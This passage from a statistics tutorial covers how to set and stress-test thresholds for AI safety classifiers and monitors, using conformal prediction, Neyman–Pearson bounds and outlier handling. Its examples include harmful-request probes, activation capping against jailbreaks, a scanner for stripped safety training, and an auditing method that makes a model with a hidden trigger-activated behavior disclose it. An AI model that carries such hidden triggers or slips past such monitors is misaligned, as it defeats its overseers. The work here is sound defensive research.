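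Three textbook distributions show the difference. In each, the following ranges contain the threshold in 90% of calibration sets of 20:

| Distribution of harmless scores | Largest score | Third largest score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 0.96 |
| Exponential with a mean of 1 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| Heavy tail, where a share of 1/*x*² lies above *x* | 2.7 to 19.8 | 1.9 to 4.9 |

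The third largest score is the 90th percentile by rank. With evenly spread scores, the maximum varies less than the third largest score because it is close to the upper limit of 1. With exponential scores, the maximum's range is about twice as wide as that of the third largest, and with the heavy-tailed distribution it is almost six times as wide. The usual advice that an inner quantile is more stable than the maximum therefore depends on the tail of the score distribution.

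The third largest of 20 scores is a more stable threshold than the maximum partly because it accepts more false alarms. Its average false-positive rate is 14.3%, compared with 4.8% for the maximum. A team needs 62 harmless examples to bring the third largest score's average down to 4.8%. In the heavy-tailed case, that threshold would lie between 3.2 and 8.7 in 90% of calibration sets, a range about a third as wide as for the maximum of 20.

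For a safety classifier, a wide gap between neighboring harmless scores matters only if harmful cases score inside it. In the invented example, the top two harmless scores are 0.41 and 0.78, a gap of 0.37, while no other neighbors are more than 0.05 apart. Six of the 10 harmful cases fall inside the wide gap. A mislabeled or odd example can also produce such a gap, as the next section discusses. If all the harmful cases scored above 0.90, raising the threshold from 0.41 to 0.78 would miss none of them.

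*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) sets the threshold of a probe for harmful requests at the 5th percentile of its scores on 100 harmful requests, separately for each of five language models. With NumPy's default interpolation, the threshold would lie almost exactly at the sixth lowest score, so a change in the lowest score would not move it unless that score rose past several others. The miss rate for new requests of the same kind would average just under 6% and usually fall between 3% and 10%. Schwarz also used those 100 scores to choose which layer of the model to read, which may make the threshold slightly optimistic.

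Although their placement was steady, these thresholds flagged too many legitimate requests to be useful. Schwarz applied them to 70 new pairs of requests, each matching a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The quantile kept the miss rate near its target even on these new requests, but the threshold was set without using any scores from harmless examples.

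### Halfway between two groups

Some methods place the threshold midway between a high percentile of one class's scores and a low percentile of the other's. In the invented example, the interpolated 99th percentile of harmless scores is 0.710 and the 1st percentile of harmful scores is 0.362. A threshold at their midpoint, 0.536, flags one harmless case and eight harmful ones. The harmless percentile is higher than the harmful one because the classes overlap.

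Kutsyk and Zieliński use a midpoint in their method for getting a fine-tuned model to describe its hidden behavior. In their main test case, a secret marker in the prompt makes the model answer in French. An auditor who doesn't know this wants the model to reveal, in English, that it sometimes switches to French. The method trains an adapter, a small add-on that pushes the model's activations toward the direction associated with the hidden behavior while the model answers questions about itself.

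Pushing too hard can make the model start speaking French, so Kutsyk and Zieliński compute a second direction that separates describing a behavior in coherent English from performing it. Because high cosine similarity to this direction is desirable, they penalize the adapter during training whenever the activations' similarity falls below a threshold, rather than above it.

The floor at each of the model's 40 layers is the midpoint between the 99th percentile of scores for 97 answers in French and the 1st percentile of scores for 18 descriptions in English. The two groups' scores did not overlap at any layer. If the midpoint lies in the gap between them and the answers are independent, the Beta law implies that, on average, at most 1 in 19 new English descriptions would fall below the floor and at most 1 in 98 new French answers would reach it.

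The floor is much more sensitive to the lowest English score than to the highest French score. If the percentiles use NumPy's default interpolation, the 1st percentile of the 18 English scores gives 83% of its weight to the lowest score. Taking the midpoint halves that weight, so if the lowest score falls by *d*, the floor falls by about 0.415*d*. The 99th percentile of the 97 French scores gives only 4% of its weight to the highest score, so if that score rises by *d*, the floor rises by 0.02*d*. The other 96% goes to the second highest score, which can raise the floor substantially, but only until it passes the highest. The lowest English score has no such limit on how far it can lower the floor.

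The weights depend heavily on the assumption that the software interpolates between scores. If it instead picked an actual score by rank, the 99th percentile of 97 scores would be the maximum and the 1st percentile of 18 would be the minimum. Each would have a weight of one half in the threshold, and the highest French score would have 25 times as much influence as under interpolation.

Collecting the French and English answers required a separate steering experiment, so Kutsyk and Zieliński also tried to set the floor from the 168 contrast pairs they had already used to find the direction. They tested two rules. The first is the same midpoint of the 1st and 99th percentiles. The second is a weighted average, with 25% of the weight on the lowest English score and 75% on the 75th percentile of the scores for performed behavior. They chose this weighted average by searching for the formula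 that best reproduced the floors from the steering experiment. Where the groups don't overlap, the weighted average gives a lower, and therefore more lenient, floor than the midpoint.

For each rule, they trained an adapter and collected 500 answers, five for each of 100 questions. An answer counts as a clean report if it correctly describes the behavior in coherent English, and as a leak if it is mostly in French.

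| Rule for the floor | Clean reports | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, from the steering experiment | 16.6% | 7 of 500 |
| Midpoint, from the contrast pairs | 4.2% | 1 of 500 |
| Weighted blend, from the contrast pairs | 29.6% | 1 of 500 |
| No floor at all | 5.2% | 0 of 500 |

Each row comes from a single training run, and other runs of the same method vary about as much as the rows do. The choice of rule therefore may not explain the sevenfold difference in clean-report rates, or why the midpoint from the contrast pairs does no better than having no floor. Kutsyk and Zieliński kept the steering-based floor and changed only the target for how closely the activations line up with the behavior direction. At targets of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40, the clean-report rate was 12.0%, 1.8%, 16.6%, 8.2%, 35.2% and 10.2%. Leaks ranged from 0 to 7.

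Such erratic swings between neighboring settings are hard to explain by the settings themselves, which suggests that much of the variation comes from chance in training. A difference between two rules could easily arise the same way. The 500 answers don't rule this out, because they measure one trained adapter fairly precisely but give little evidence of how another adapter trained under the same rule would behave. A fair comparison would train several adapters per rule with different random seeds and check whether the gap between rules exceeds the spread within each rule.

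Some evidence suggests that the simple midpoint from the contrast pairs is usable. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it to a second model, Gemma-4-12B, with four hidden behaviors. Between 0% and 39% of questions drew at least one correct report without the adapter, compared with between 40% and 89% with it. They did not try the other rules on that model, so the result supports the method as a whole more than the rule for setting its floor.

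### Percentiles of a very large sample

Activation capping, the method from *The Assistant Axis*, also keeps a score above a floor, but its floor comes from 912,000 responses. The score is the projection of the model's activations onto a direction that runs from role-played characters toward the model's default Assistant character. Lu and colleagues write the adjustment as

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

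where *h* is the activation, *v* the direction, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ the projection and τ the floor. If the floor is 10 and the projection is 7, the method adds three units of *v*, which brings the projection up to exactly 10. If the projection is already 10 or more, nothing changes.

Lu and colleagues compared floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections. They applied each to several ranges of layers and measured harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts and performance on four capability benchmarks. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off. With suitable layers, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance.

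About 9,120 of the 912,000 responses lie below the 1st percentile, so even that threshold doesn't depend on a few extreme examples. With the 18 English descriptions, a single answer mostly determined the 1st percentile. The responses share a limited set of roles and questions, so they are worth fewer than 912,000 independent examples, but the exact position of each percentile is still unlikely to matter much. Lu and colleagues could treat the percentiles as different operating points and choose between them by measuring the effects of each. However, they chose the percentile and the layers using the same tests that produced the headline figure of 60%, so that figure may be slightly optimistic.

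The 25th percentile here is not an error rate either, because the 912,000 responses mix ordinary Assistant answers with role-play. A quarter of all the responses lie below the floor, but the share of ordinary answers below it could be quite different. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, describes capping as intervening only when activations leave their normal range and keeping most behavior unchanged. But Lu and colleagues report that the average Assistant response lies close to the 25th percentile. If so, the floor must adjust many ordinary responses, though perhaps only slightly. The benchmark results suggest that these adjustments do little harm, but they don't show that the adjustments are rare.

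### A gradual threshold between a quantile and the maximum

A system that can act with varying strength doesn't have to choose between an inner quantile and the maximum. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, steer models toward truthful, helpful or non-toxic answers, and they want to leave a prompt alone if it is unlike the examples behind the method. Each prompt gets a score for how unlike those examples it is. The method compares this score with the scores of a reference set of familiar prompts and finds *r*, the share of reference scores that are lower. The steering strength is then multiplied by

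*g* = min{1, (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)}

where *p* is a percentile that the user chooses. Steering runs at full strength up to that percentile, weakens in steps above it, and stops once the score exceeds every reference score. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, removing this gate made the model worse at tasks unlike the steering data.

Suppose the 20 harmless scores in the invented example were the reference scores, with *p* set to 0.9. A new prompt scoring 0.41 or less would get full steering, because at most 18 of the 20 reference scores are lower. A prompt scoring above 0.41 and up to 0.78 would get half strength, and anything higher would get none. The highest reference score still determines where steering stops, but it affects only whether a prompt gets half strength or none. If that score were 0.45 instead of 0.78, a prompt scoring 0.60 would go from half strength to none, while a prompt scoring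 0.40 would still get full steering.

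## When one unusual example sets the threshold

In the invented example, removing the harmless case at 0.78 lowers the extreme-value threshold to 0.41 and raises the number of harmful cases caught from three to nine. A single harmful case can also shift a threshold. A threshold set just below the lowest harmful score, 0.35, flags 3 of the 20 harmless cases. Removing that harmful case raises the threshold to just below 0.48, where it flags only one harmless case.

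When a team sets the threshold to limit false positives, one harmless example with an unusually high score raises it, and the system misses more harmful cases. If the team limits misses instead, an unusually low score on a harmful example lowers the threshold and causes more false positives. A team that calibrates only on harmless examples sees a false-positive rate of 0% at a threshold of 0.78 and has no sign that the system is missing more harmful cases.

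### Influence and breakdown point

Robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are bad, has two measures of how much a threshold depends on a few examples. The influence of an example is how much the threshold changes when the team removes that example. If the threshold is the highest harmless score, the case at 0.78 has an influence of 0.37 and the other 19 harmless cases have none. The breakdown point is the smallest share of examples that could push the threshold as far as the scale allows if they took the worst possible values.

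If the threshold is the *r*-th largest of *n* harmless scores, up to *r* − 1 bad examples can score above it while the threshold remains a genuine harmless score. With *r* bad examples, one of them becomes the threshold, so the breakdown point is *r*/*n*. This is 5% for the largest of 20 scores and 10% for the second largest.

Bad examples shift the threshold even when there are too few for one of them to set it. Davis and Hamilton (2021) give an example from eye testing in *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision*. Disease lowers the measurement, and the limit is the 2.5th percentile of 100 supposedly healthy people, which is the third lowest result. If three of the 100 have the disease and the lowest results, one of them sets the limit. If only two do, the limit is the lowest healthy result instead of the third lowest healthy result.

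Interpolated percentiles can break down sooner, because they may give the maximum some weight. The effect is small when scores range from 0 to 1. For example, raising the harmless score of 0.78 to 1 moves the interpolated 95th percentile only from 0.4285 to 0.4395. Log-odds have no upper limit, so on that scale a single example could raise the same percentile by any amount.

### How often a wrong label sets the threshold

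Suppose that each case labeled harmless has a 3% chance of actually being harmful, independently of the others. (The 3% is an assumption. Reviewers of the kitchen-robot instructions described earlier saw harmful intent in 10% of those written to be harmless.) The chance that at least one of 20 labels is wrong is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. The table compares the number of wrong labels with the number each threshold tolerates, taking percentiles by rank:

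| Harmless examples | Threshold | Wrong labels tolerated | Chance of more than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Largest | 0 | 46% |
| 20 | 95th percentile (second largest) | 1 | 12% |
| 100 | 95th percentile (sixth largest) | 5 | 8% |
| 100 | 99th percentile (second largest) | 1 | 81% |
| 200 | 99th percentile (third largest) | 2 | 94% |

More data makes the problem worse at the 99th percentile. Wrong labels make up 3% of the sample, but the threshold can tolerate only 1%, so the number of excess wrong labels grows with the sample. A larger sample helps only if the share of wrong labels is below the target false-positive rate. A team that wants a 1% rate should probably spend some of its reviewing time checking the labels it has before collecting more.

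These figures assume that every mislabeled case scores higher than every genuinely harmless one, which is nearly true for a good classifier. In the invented example, nine of the 10 harmful cases score above 0.41. If no genuinely harmless case scored above 0.41, a mislabeled case would have the highest score in about 42% of samples of 20 and the second highest in about 10%.

### Leaving out each example in turn

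A team can find the examples that decide its threshold with a short check that needs no new data:

1. Freeze the classifier and write the threshold rule as a rank, such as "the second largest harmless score".
2. Remove one example, recompute the threshold, put the example back, and repeat for every example.
3. Apply each resulting threshold to the full calibration set, and report the range of thresholds and operating points.
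4. Read every example whose removal changes the threshold.
5. Have someone who has not seen the scores label those examples again.

In the invented example, the check gives these ranges:

| Rule | Threshold with all examples | Range with one left out | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest harmless score | 0.78 | 0.41 to 0.78 | 3 to 9 of 10 | 0 to 1 of 20 |
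| Second largest harmless score | 0.41 | 0.36 to 0.41 | 9 of 10 | 1 to 2 of 20 |
| Just below the lowest harmful score | 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.48 | 9 to 10 of 10 | 1 to 3 of 20 |

The rule has to be a rank because the rank that a percentile corresponds to can change when the sample shrinks. The 95th percentile of 20 scores is the second largest, but the 95th percentile of 19 scores is the largest. With a percentile rule, removing any harmless case other than the one at 0.78 would appear to raise the threshold from 0.41 to 0.78, only because of rounding.

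The check can also miss outliers that come in pairs. If the sample held both the odd case, at 0.78, and a paraphrase of it, at 0.77, removing either one would barely change the maximum, and the threshold would look stable. The team should also leave out whole groups, such as all the examples from one template or author.

The reviewer in the last step should get the deciding examples mixed with others, without their scores or original labels. A reviewer who knows that a request labeled harmless scored 0.78 may be inclined to call it harmful, which would also improve the detection rate.

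Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, ran a leave-one-out check on 14 language models. The study's scanner looks for signs that someone has removed a model's safety training. It uses 16 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and scores each model by how many standard deviations separate its activations for the two kinds of prompt. A low score suggests that the safety training has been removed. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.0.

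Messenger had chosen these cut-offs on the same 14 models. Recomputing them from 13 models at a time gave passing thresholds from 2.97 to 4.55 and classified 10 of the 14 held-out models correctly (71%). On the calibration models, Messenger reports 100% accuracy for any passing threshold from 3.5 to 4.5, but presents this only as a test of internal consistency. The 100% figure is hard to reconcile with the individual scores, because two models with weakened safety training scored 4.54 and 5.45 and would pass at any threshold in that range. By the labels used in the leave-one-out check, the original cut-offs classify 11 of the 14 models correctly, so holding models out reduced the number of correct classifications by one, rather than by the four that the 100% figure would imply.

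The large shift in the threshold changed few decisions because only two of the 14 models score strictly between 2.97 and 4.55. The scores are less stable than the threshold. When Messenger resampled the 16 prompt pairs, the typical 95% interval for a score was 3.4 wide, about twice the range of the thresholds.

Some of the four errors may come from wrong labels. The study labels Mistral-7B-Instruct as safety-trained, but the model scored 1.39 and complied with 95% of 20 harmful requests. Messenger ran those requests on all 14 models, which is fairer than rechecking only the models the scanner misclassified.

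Under an extreme-value rule, labeling Mistral as safety-trained would have reduced the number of base or modified models the scanner flagged from six of seven to four. If the passing threshold were the lowest score among the seven models labeled as safety-trained, it would be 1.39 with Mistral included and 4.55 without it.

### Wrong labels, artifacts and real rare cases

What the team should do with the deciding example depends on why its score is unusual. If the label is wrong, the team should correct it and keep the example. For example, if the case at 0.78 turned out to be harmful, the highest of the 19 remaining harmless scores would be 0.41, and a threshold of 0.41 would catch 10 of the 11 harmful cases.

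Duplicates should count as one example. Otherwise, two copies of the case that scored 0.78 would make the second largest score 0.78 as well, and the quantile threshold would no longer protect against a single unusual example.

A formatting artifact is harder to judge. If an export script added stray markup that raised the score, the team can clean the text and score it again. But if real users also paste text with that markup, the example belongs in the set as it is.

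The remaining possibility is that the example is real but rare, such as a nurse asking which dose of a drug is lethal. One such case in 20 harmless examples gives little information about how common these requests are. The exact 95% interval for their share of harmless traffic is about 0.1% to 25%. Deleting the case as unrepresentative invalidates the error bound.

The Beta law from the previous section shows how much a team underestimates its false-positive rate if it ignores a deleted score. Suppose the team deletes the highest of 20 genuine scores and uses the next one as its threshold. That threshold is the second largest of 20 scores, so its average false-positive rate is 9.5%, with a 95% upper bound of 21.6%. Treating it as the largest of 19 would give an average of 5.0% and a bound of 14.6%. If the team deletes the top score only when it looks odd, the average lies between 4.8%, the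 figure for the largest of 20, and 9.5%.

The team may still use 0.41. It can report the threshold as the second largest of 20 scores and accept the weaker bound, which holds even if the team chose between the top two ranks after seeing the scores. It could also collect more requests of the same kind or send such requests to a separate check. If it retrains the classifier to handle them better, it needs a new calibration set.

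### How medical laboratories treat outliers

Medical laboratories have long faced this problem. They compare a patient's result with a reference interval, usually the middle 95% of results from healthy people. A sick person in the healthy sample can widen the interval, just as a harmful request among the harmless ones can raise a threshold.

The usual standard is *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (2010), from CLSI, which writes guidelines for laboratories. It recommends at least 120 healthy people for each group that needs its own interval, such as each sex or age range. According to Davis and Hamilton, 120 is the smallest sample that gives an exact 90% confidence interval for each limit from ranks alone. The upper limit is then roughly the third largest result, so two bad results at the top would not set it. CLSI acknowledges that very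 few laboratories carry out such studies.

Laboratories often screen for outliers with one of two tests. A common version of Dixon's test flags the highest value if its distance from the second-highest is at least a third of the full range. In the invented example, that distance is 0.37 and the range is 0.74, so the test flags the case at 0.78. Tukey's test flags values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. With NumPy's default quartiles, the cut-off is 0.52, so this test flags the same case.

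Both tests measure how unusual a score is but can't identify the cause, and their false-alarm rates depend on the shape of the distribution. Davis and Hamilton calculate that a stricter version of Tukey's test, with a multiplier of 3, rejects two genuine values per million from a normal distribution but two per thousand from a skewed one. They advise laboratories to look first for a measurement error, a departure from the protocol, or a person who should not have been in the sample, and to lean toward keeping data.

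Studies differ in how they treat flagged values. *Clinical Chemistry and Hematology Values in Captive European Mink (Mustela lutreola)* ran both tests and kept every flagged value, because none had a plausible technical or biological cause. *Establishment and Application of a Quantitative Lipemia Index as a Novel Indicator* deleted 6 of its 132 samples after Tukey's test flagged them, and described this rate as in line with an expected 5%. But on normally distributed data, the test flags only about 0.7% of values, or one sample in 132. If the six were genuine high results, about 7% of healthy donors would fall above the new upper limit instead of the intended 2.5%.

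Small samples have their own rules. Davis and Hamilton give the following advice, which a team with a small calibration set could adopt almost unchanged:

| Healthy people in the sample | What to report |
|---|---|
| 20 to 39 | Limits from a robust method or a fitted distribution, with a histogram, the median or mean, and the lowest and highest values |
| 10 to 19 | A ranked list of all values, with only the median or mean calculated |
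| Fewer than 10 | No reference data |

Geffré, Braun and colleagues, in *Estimation of reference intervals from small samples*, show why such caution is necessary. They had blood creatinine results from 1,439 healthy dogs, which gave an upper limit of 150.4 micromoles per liter. They then drew 20 samples of 27 dogs and used the highest value in each as the upper limit. The median of these limits was also 150.4, but they ranged from 125 to 239. With 120 dogs per sample, the range was 140 to 179.

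More elaborate methods did not solve the problem. One approach transformed the data to make them more symmetric, then applied a robust method that gives less weight to distant values. Its upper limits ranged from 122 to 363. Geffré and colleagues recommend plotting every value and comparing the limits from several methods.

A laboratory can also borrow an interval and check it on 20 local people. It accepts the interval if no more than two fall outside, and tests 20 more if three or four do. The first round accepts the interval 92% of the time if exactly 5% of healthy people fall outside it, and still accepts it 68% of the time if 10% do. *A Novel Tool for the Rapid and Transparent Verification of Reference Intervals* reports that the check's results reproduce poorly and that it cannot detect an interval that is too wide. Similarly, if a safety team checks a borrowed threshold on 20 harmless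 cases, a threshold that is far too high will pass easily.

### Contaminated calibration data

Conformal prediction, explained in the next section, chooses a threshold by rank to keep the average error rate within a limit. Its guarantee requires calibration examples that are exchangeable with future cases of the same class. A few harmful requests among the harmless examples violate this requirement, and statisticians have studied how much they affect the guarantee.

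Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, derive worst-case limits for prediction intervals, and the part about quantiles applies to any score. Suppose that a share δ of the calibration data comes from some other source, which may be anything at all, and that δ is smaller than the target rate α. In a large sample, the false-positive rate on clean data then lies between

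(α − δ)/(1 − δ) and α/(1 − δ)

With a target false-alarm rate (α) of 5% and 3% of labels wrong (δ), the actual rate ranges from 2.1% to 5.2%, so it exceeds the target by at most 0.2 percentage points. Aiming for α(1 − δ), here 4.85%, brings the upper limit back to 5%. If δ is at least α, as with a 1% target and 3% wrong labels, the threshold has no upper limit.

A narrow range of false-positive rates can correspond to a wide range of scores. The largest possible shift in the threshold is inversely proportional to the density of clean scores near it, so where there are almost no clean scores, as between 0.41 and 0.78, a small change in rank can move the threshold a long way.

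Contamination usually makes thresholds too high. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove that contamination lowers the average false-positive rate as long as, on average, more than a share α of the contaminating examples score above the threshold. Any reasonably accurate classifier should meet this condition unless the contamination is adversarial. Attacks designed to score low would add low scores to the harmless sample, which would lower the threshold and push the false-positive rate above the limit. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) also found the standard method considerably too cautious on contaminated data, and its correction produced narrower prediction intervals.

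Bashari and colleagues then compared ways of cleaning the calibration set. In six image experiments, the normal cases came from one dataset and the outliers from another. With 5% contamination and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the averages were:

| Treatment of the calibration set | False-positive rate | Detection rate relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the top 5% of scores unchecked | 3.6% | 4.2 |
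| Check the 50 highest scores and delete only true outliers | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Check 50 random examples and calibrate only on the normal ones | 0% | 0 |
| Remove every outlier (not possible in practice) | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the top-scoring examples without checking their labels catches the most outliers, but only because it produces more than three times as many false alarms as the limit allows. Checking those labels first gains nearly as much as perfect cleaning and stays within the limit. The same 50 labels would not work as a separate calibration set, because 50 scores are too few to support a 1% limit.

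This suggests that when harmless traffic is plentiful, a good way to use a small labeling budget is to calibrate on a large, mostly harmless sample and check only its highest scores. The supporting theorem allows at most α(*n* + 1) checks, so 50 checks at a 1% target require about 5,000 examples. It also raises the error limit by up to 1/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of clean examples. This increase is negligible for 5,000 examples but not for 20. In the invented example with a 5% target, the theorem allows one check. If that check removed the case at 0.78, the limit would rise to 10%.

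A team that can't check labels may want to filter out suspicious examples automatically. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, points out that filtering creates a new distribution rather than restoring the clean one, and that this distribution may differ from both the clean and the contaminated data. Filtering helps if it removes bad examples much more often than good ones and if, among the good ones, removal is unrelated to the classifier's score. For example, a filter that keeps 95% of good examples and 20% of bad ones cuts contamination from 3% to about 0.6%.

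Filtering on the classifier's own score badly violates the second condition. If a team discards the highest-scoring 5% of genuinely harmless requests and then sets the threshold to flag 5% of the rest, the true false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9.8%. Filtering out requests with broken encoding would be safer, but it would leave most wrong labels in place because a mislabeled request can be well formatted.

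Another approach keeps all the examples and corrects for labeling errors mathematically. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a method that uses noisy labels and a noise rate to estimate how often a threshold would succeed on correct labels, then picks the threshold that meets the target. The method assumes that every label is equally likely to have been replaced with a random one. Reviewers of safety data probably make most of their mistakes on borderline requests, which would violate that assumption. The noise rate also has to be estimated, which is hard with few labels. At a 3% error rate, a careful recheck of 30 labels would find only about one mistake.

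## Guaranteed error rates from conformal prediction and Neyman–Pearson classification

A team usually starts with a limit, such as a false-positive rate of at most 5%, and looks for a threshold that meets it. Two statistical methods use the limit to choose which of the sorted scores becomes the threshold, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. Split conformal prediction keeps the error rate within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. Neyman–Pearson classification keeps it within the limit for the team's actual threshold, with a stated confidence such as 95%. This guarantee is stronger, but at 95% confidence it requires about three times as many examples.

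### Split conformal calibration

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to the output of any model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it mainly as a way to produce sets of possible answers that contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. The "split" version keeps the calibration examples apart from the training data. For a safety classifier with a limit α on false positives, the steps are:

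1. Freeze the classifier and choose α.
2. Score *n* harmless examples that played no part in building the classifier, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. If *k* is at most *n*, use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is larger than *n*, issue no finite threshold.
5. Raise an alarm when a new score is strictly above the threshold.

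Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use this rule for a detector of adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make an image classifier err. The 20 harmless scores in the invented example give:

| Limit on false positives | (*n* + 1)(1 − α) | Rank *k* | Threshold | Harmful cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.9 | 19 | 0.41 | 9 of 10 |
| 5% | 19.95 | 20 | 0.78 | 3 of 10 |
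| 1% | 20.79 | 21 | None | – |

The ordinary 95th percentile of these scores, taken by rank, is 0.41. Using *n* + 1 instead of *n* raises the threshold by one rank, which here means six fewer detections.

A finite threshold exists when (*n* + 1)(1 − α) ≤ *n*, or equivalently *n* ≥ 1/α − 1. The team therefore needs at least 9 harmless examples for a 10% limit, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

With fewer examples, a system that never raises an alarm still satisfies the false-positive limit, and one that always raises an alarm satisfies a limit on misses. Neither is useful as a monitor, so the team should abstain.

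### Why the average guarantee holds

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Suppose that no two scores tie and that the calibration examples and the new harmless case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution.

1. Sort the new score together with the *n* calibration scores. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to hold each of the *n* + 1 ranks.
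2. The new score is above the threshold exactly when at least *k* calibration scores lie below it, so its rank must be *k* + 1 or higher. There are *n* + 1 − *k* such ranks.
3. The probability of a false alarm is therefore (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1). Because *k* is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − α), this is at most α.

In the invented example, the probability is 2/21 (9.5%) at a threshold of 0.41 and 1/21 (4.8%) at 0.78, which matches the averages from the Beta distribution. Rounding up moves the threshold by less than one rank, so without ties the probability also stays above α − 1/(*n* + 1).

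The proof does not assume that the classifier is accurate. If its scores were random numbers, the 5% limit would still hold, but the threshold would catch only about 5% of harmful cases. Angelopoulos and Bates likewise note that the guarantee for prediction sets holds for any score, but a bad score makes the sets useless.

### The owner of one threshold

The 4.8% is a probability over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Once the team has its 20 scores, the threshold is fixed and has a single true false-positive rate. By the Beta law described earlier, the conformal threshold for a 5% limit exceeds that limit in 36% of calibration sets of this size, and the threshold for a 10% limit exceeds its limit in 39%.

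If a company set thresholds for 100 products, each from its own 20 harmless examples, their false-positive rates would average about 4.8%, but about 36 of them would exceed 5%. A team with one product has only one threshold, so it can't rely on the average. If its examples happen to produce a threshold that is too low, that threshold applies to every future case, and the extra false alarms continue until someone recalibrates.

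More data reduces this spread, but slowly. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. With that many examples and a 10% limit, the true error rate of a threshold typically falls between 8% and 12%.

Measured false-positive rates still vary somewhat even with 5,000 calibration examples. Yun and colleagues used 5,000 normal images to calibrate their detector for a 5% false-positive limit, then measured a rate of 5.58% on 5,000 other normal images. Random variation in the two samples gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, so an excess of 0.58 points is not surprising.

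### A limit that holds with stated confidence

Neyman–Pearson classification caps one type of error and makes the other as small as possible, an aim it takes from the classical theory of hypothesis testing of the same name. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) applies this aim to any classifier that produces a score. A team using the method chooses a limit α on the false-positive rate and an acceptable chance δ that the threshold's true false-positive rate exceeds α. It then sets the threshold at the lowest calibration score that keeps this chance at or below δ, because a higher threshold would only lose detections.

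The Beta law gives this chance for each rank. Counted from the bottom of the list, the *k*-th lowest of *n* independent scores breaks the limit with probability

*v*(*k*) = Σ *C*(*n*, *j*) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

Suppose the team in the invented example accepts a 25% limit with δ at 5%. The chance of exceeding the limit is 0.3% with the threshold at the highest score, 2.4% at the second highest and 9.1% at the third highest. The rule therefore sets the threshold at the second highest score, 0.41.

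The highest score is the safest choice available, and its chance of breaking the limit is (1 − α)ⁿ. If even this is greater than δ, no calibration score will do. A threshold therefore requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Limit on the error rate | Average guarantee | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
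|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

(The discussion in Tong and colleagues swaps two of these numbers, giving 45 for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. Their own formula gives the values in the table.)

At these minimum sizes the threshold is the highest harmless score, so a single mislabeled or unusual example can determine it. To use the second highest score instead, at 95% confidence, a team needs 46 examples for a 10% limit, 93 for 5% and 473 for 1%.

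With 20 harmless examples, the tightest limit the team can certify at 95% confidence is the 13.9% found earlier for the highest score. Smaller limits come with less confidence. The threshold of 0.78 meets a 10% limit with 88% confidence and a 5% limit with 64%.

### How much the simple rule gets wrong

Tong and colleagues tested the usual practice in a simulation by choosing, in each of 1,000 datasets, the lowest threshold with an observed false-positive rate of at most 5%. Each dataset had 1,000 cases, split about evenly between two classes. Scores in both classes were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean was 0 in the class they wanted to protect and 2 in the other.

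Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-positive rate within the limit, because a threshold that matches the limit on the sample is about as likely to have a true rate above it as below it. Each dataset had around 500 cases of the protected class, so small samples don't explain the failure. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did no better. The paper's rule, with δ at 5%, kept the true rate within the limit in at least 95% of datasets.

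The extra confidence lowers the detection rate, especially in small samples. With the same two normal distributions, a threshold with a true false-positive rate of exactly 5% catches 64% of the other class. With 59 harmless examples, the certified threshold is the highest of their scores, which typically has a false-positive rate of about 1.2% and catches about 39%. With 372 examples, it is the 12th highest score and typically catches about 56%.

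In safety work, the class whose error rate must be limited is often the rare one. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where a miss is the error to control. A mass killing followed only 60 of the 6,365 observations. They used half of the 60 to train the classifier and half to set the threshold. For their best classifier, they suggest limiting the miss rate to 20%, with 90% confidence, if analysts can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other cases.

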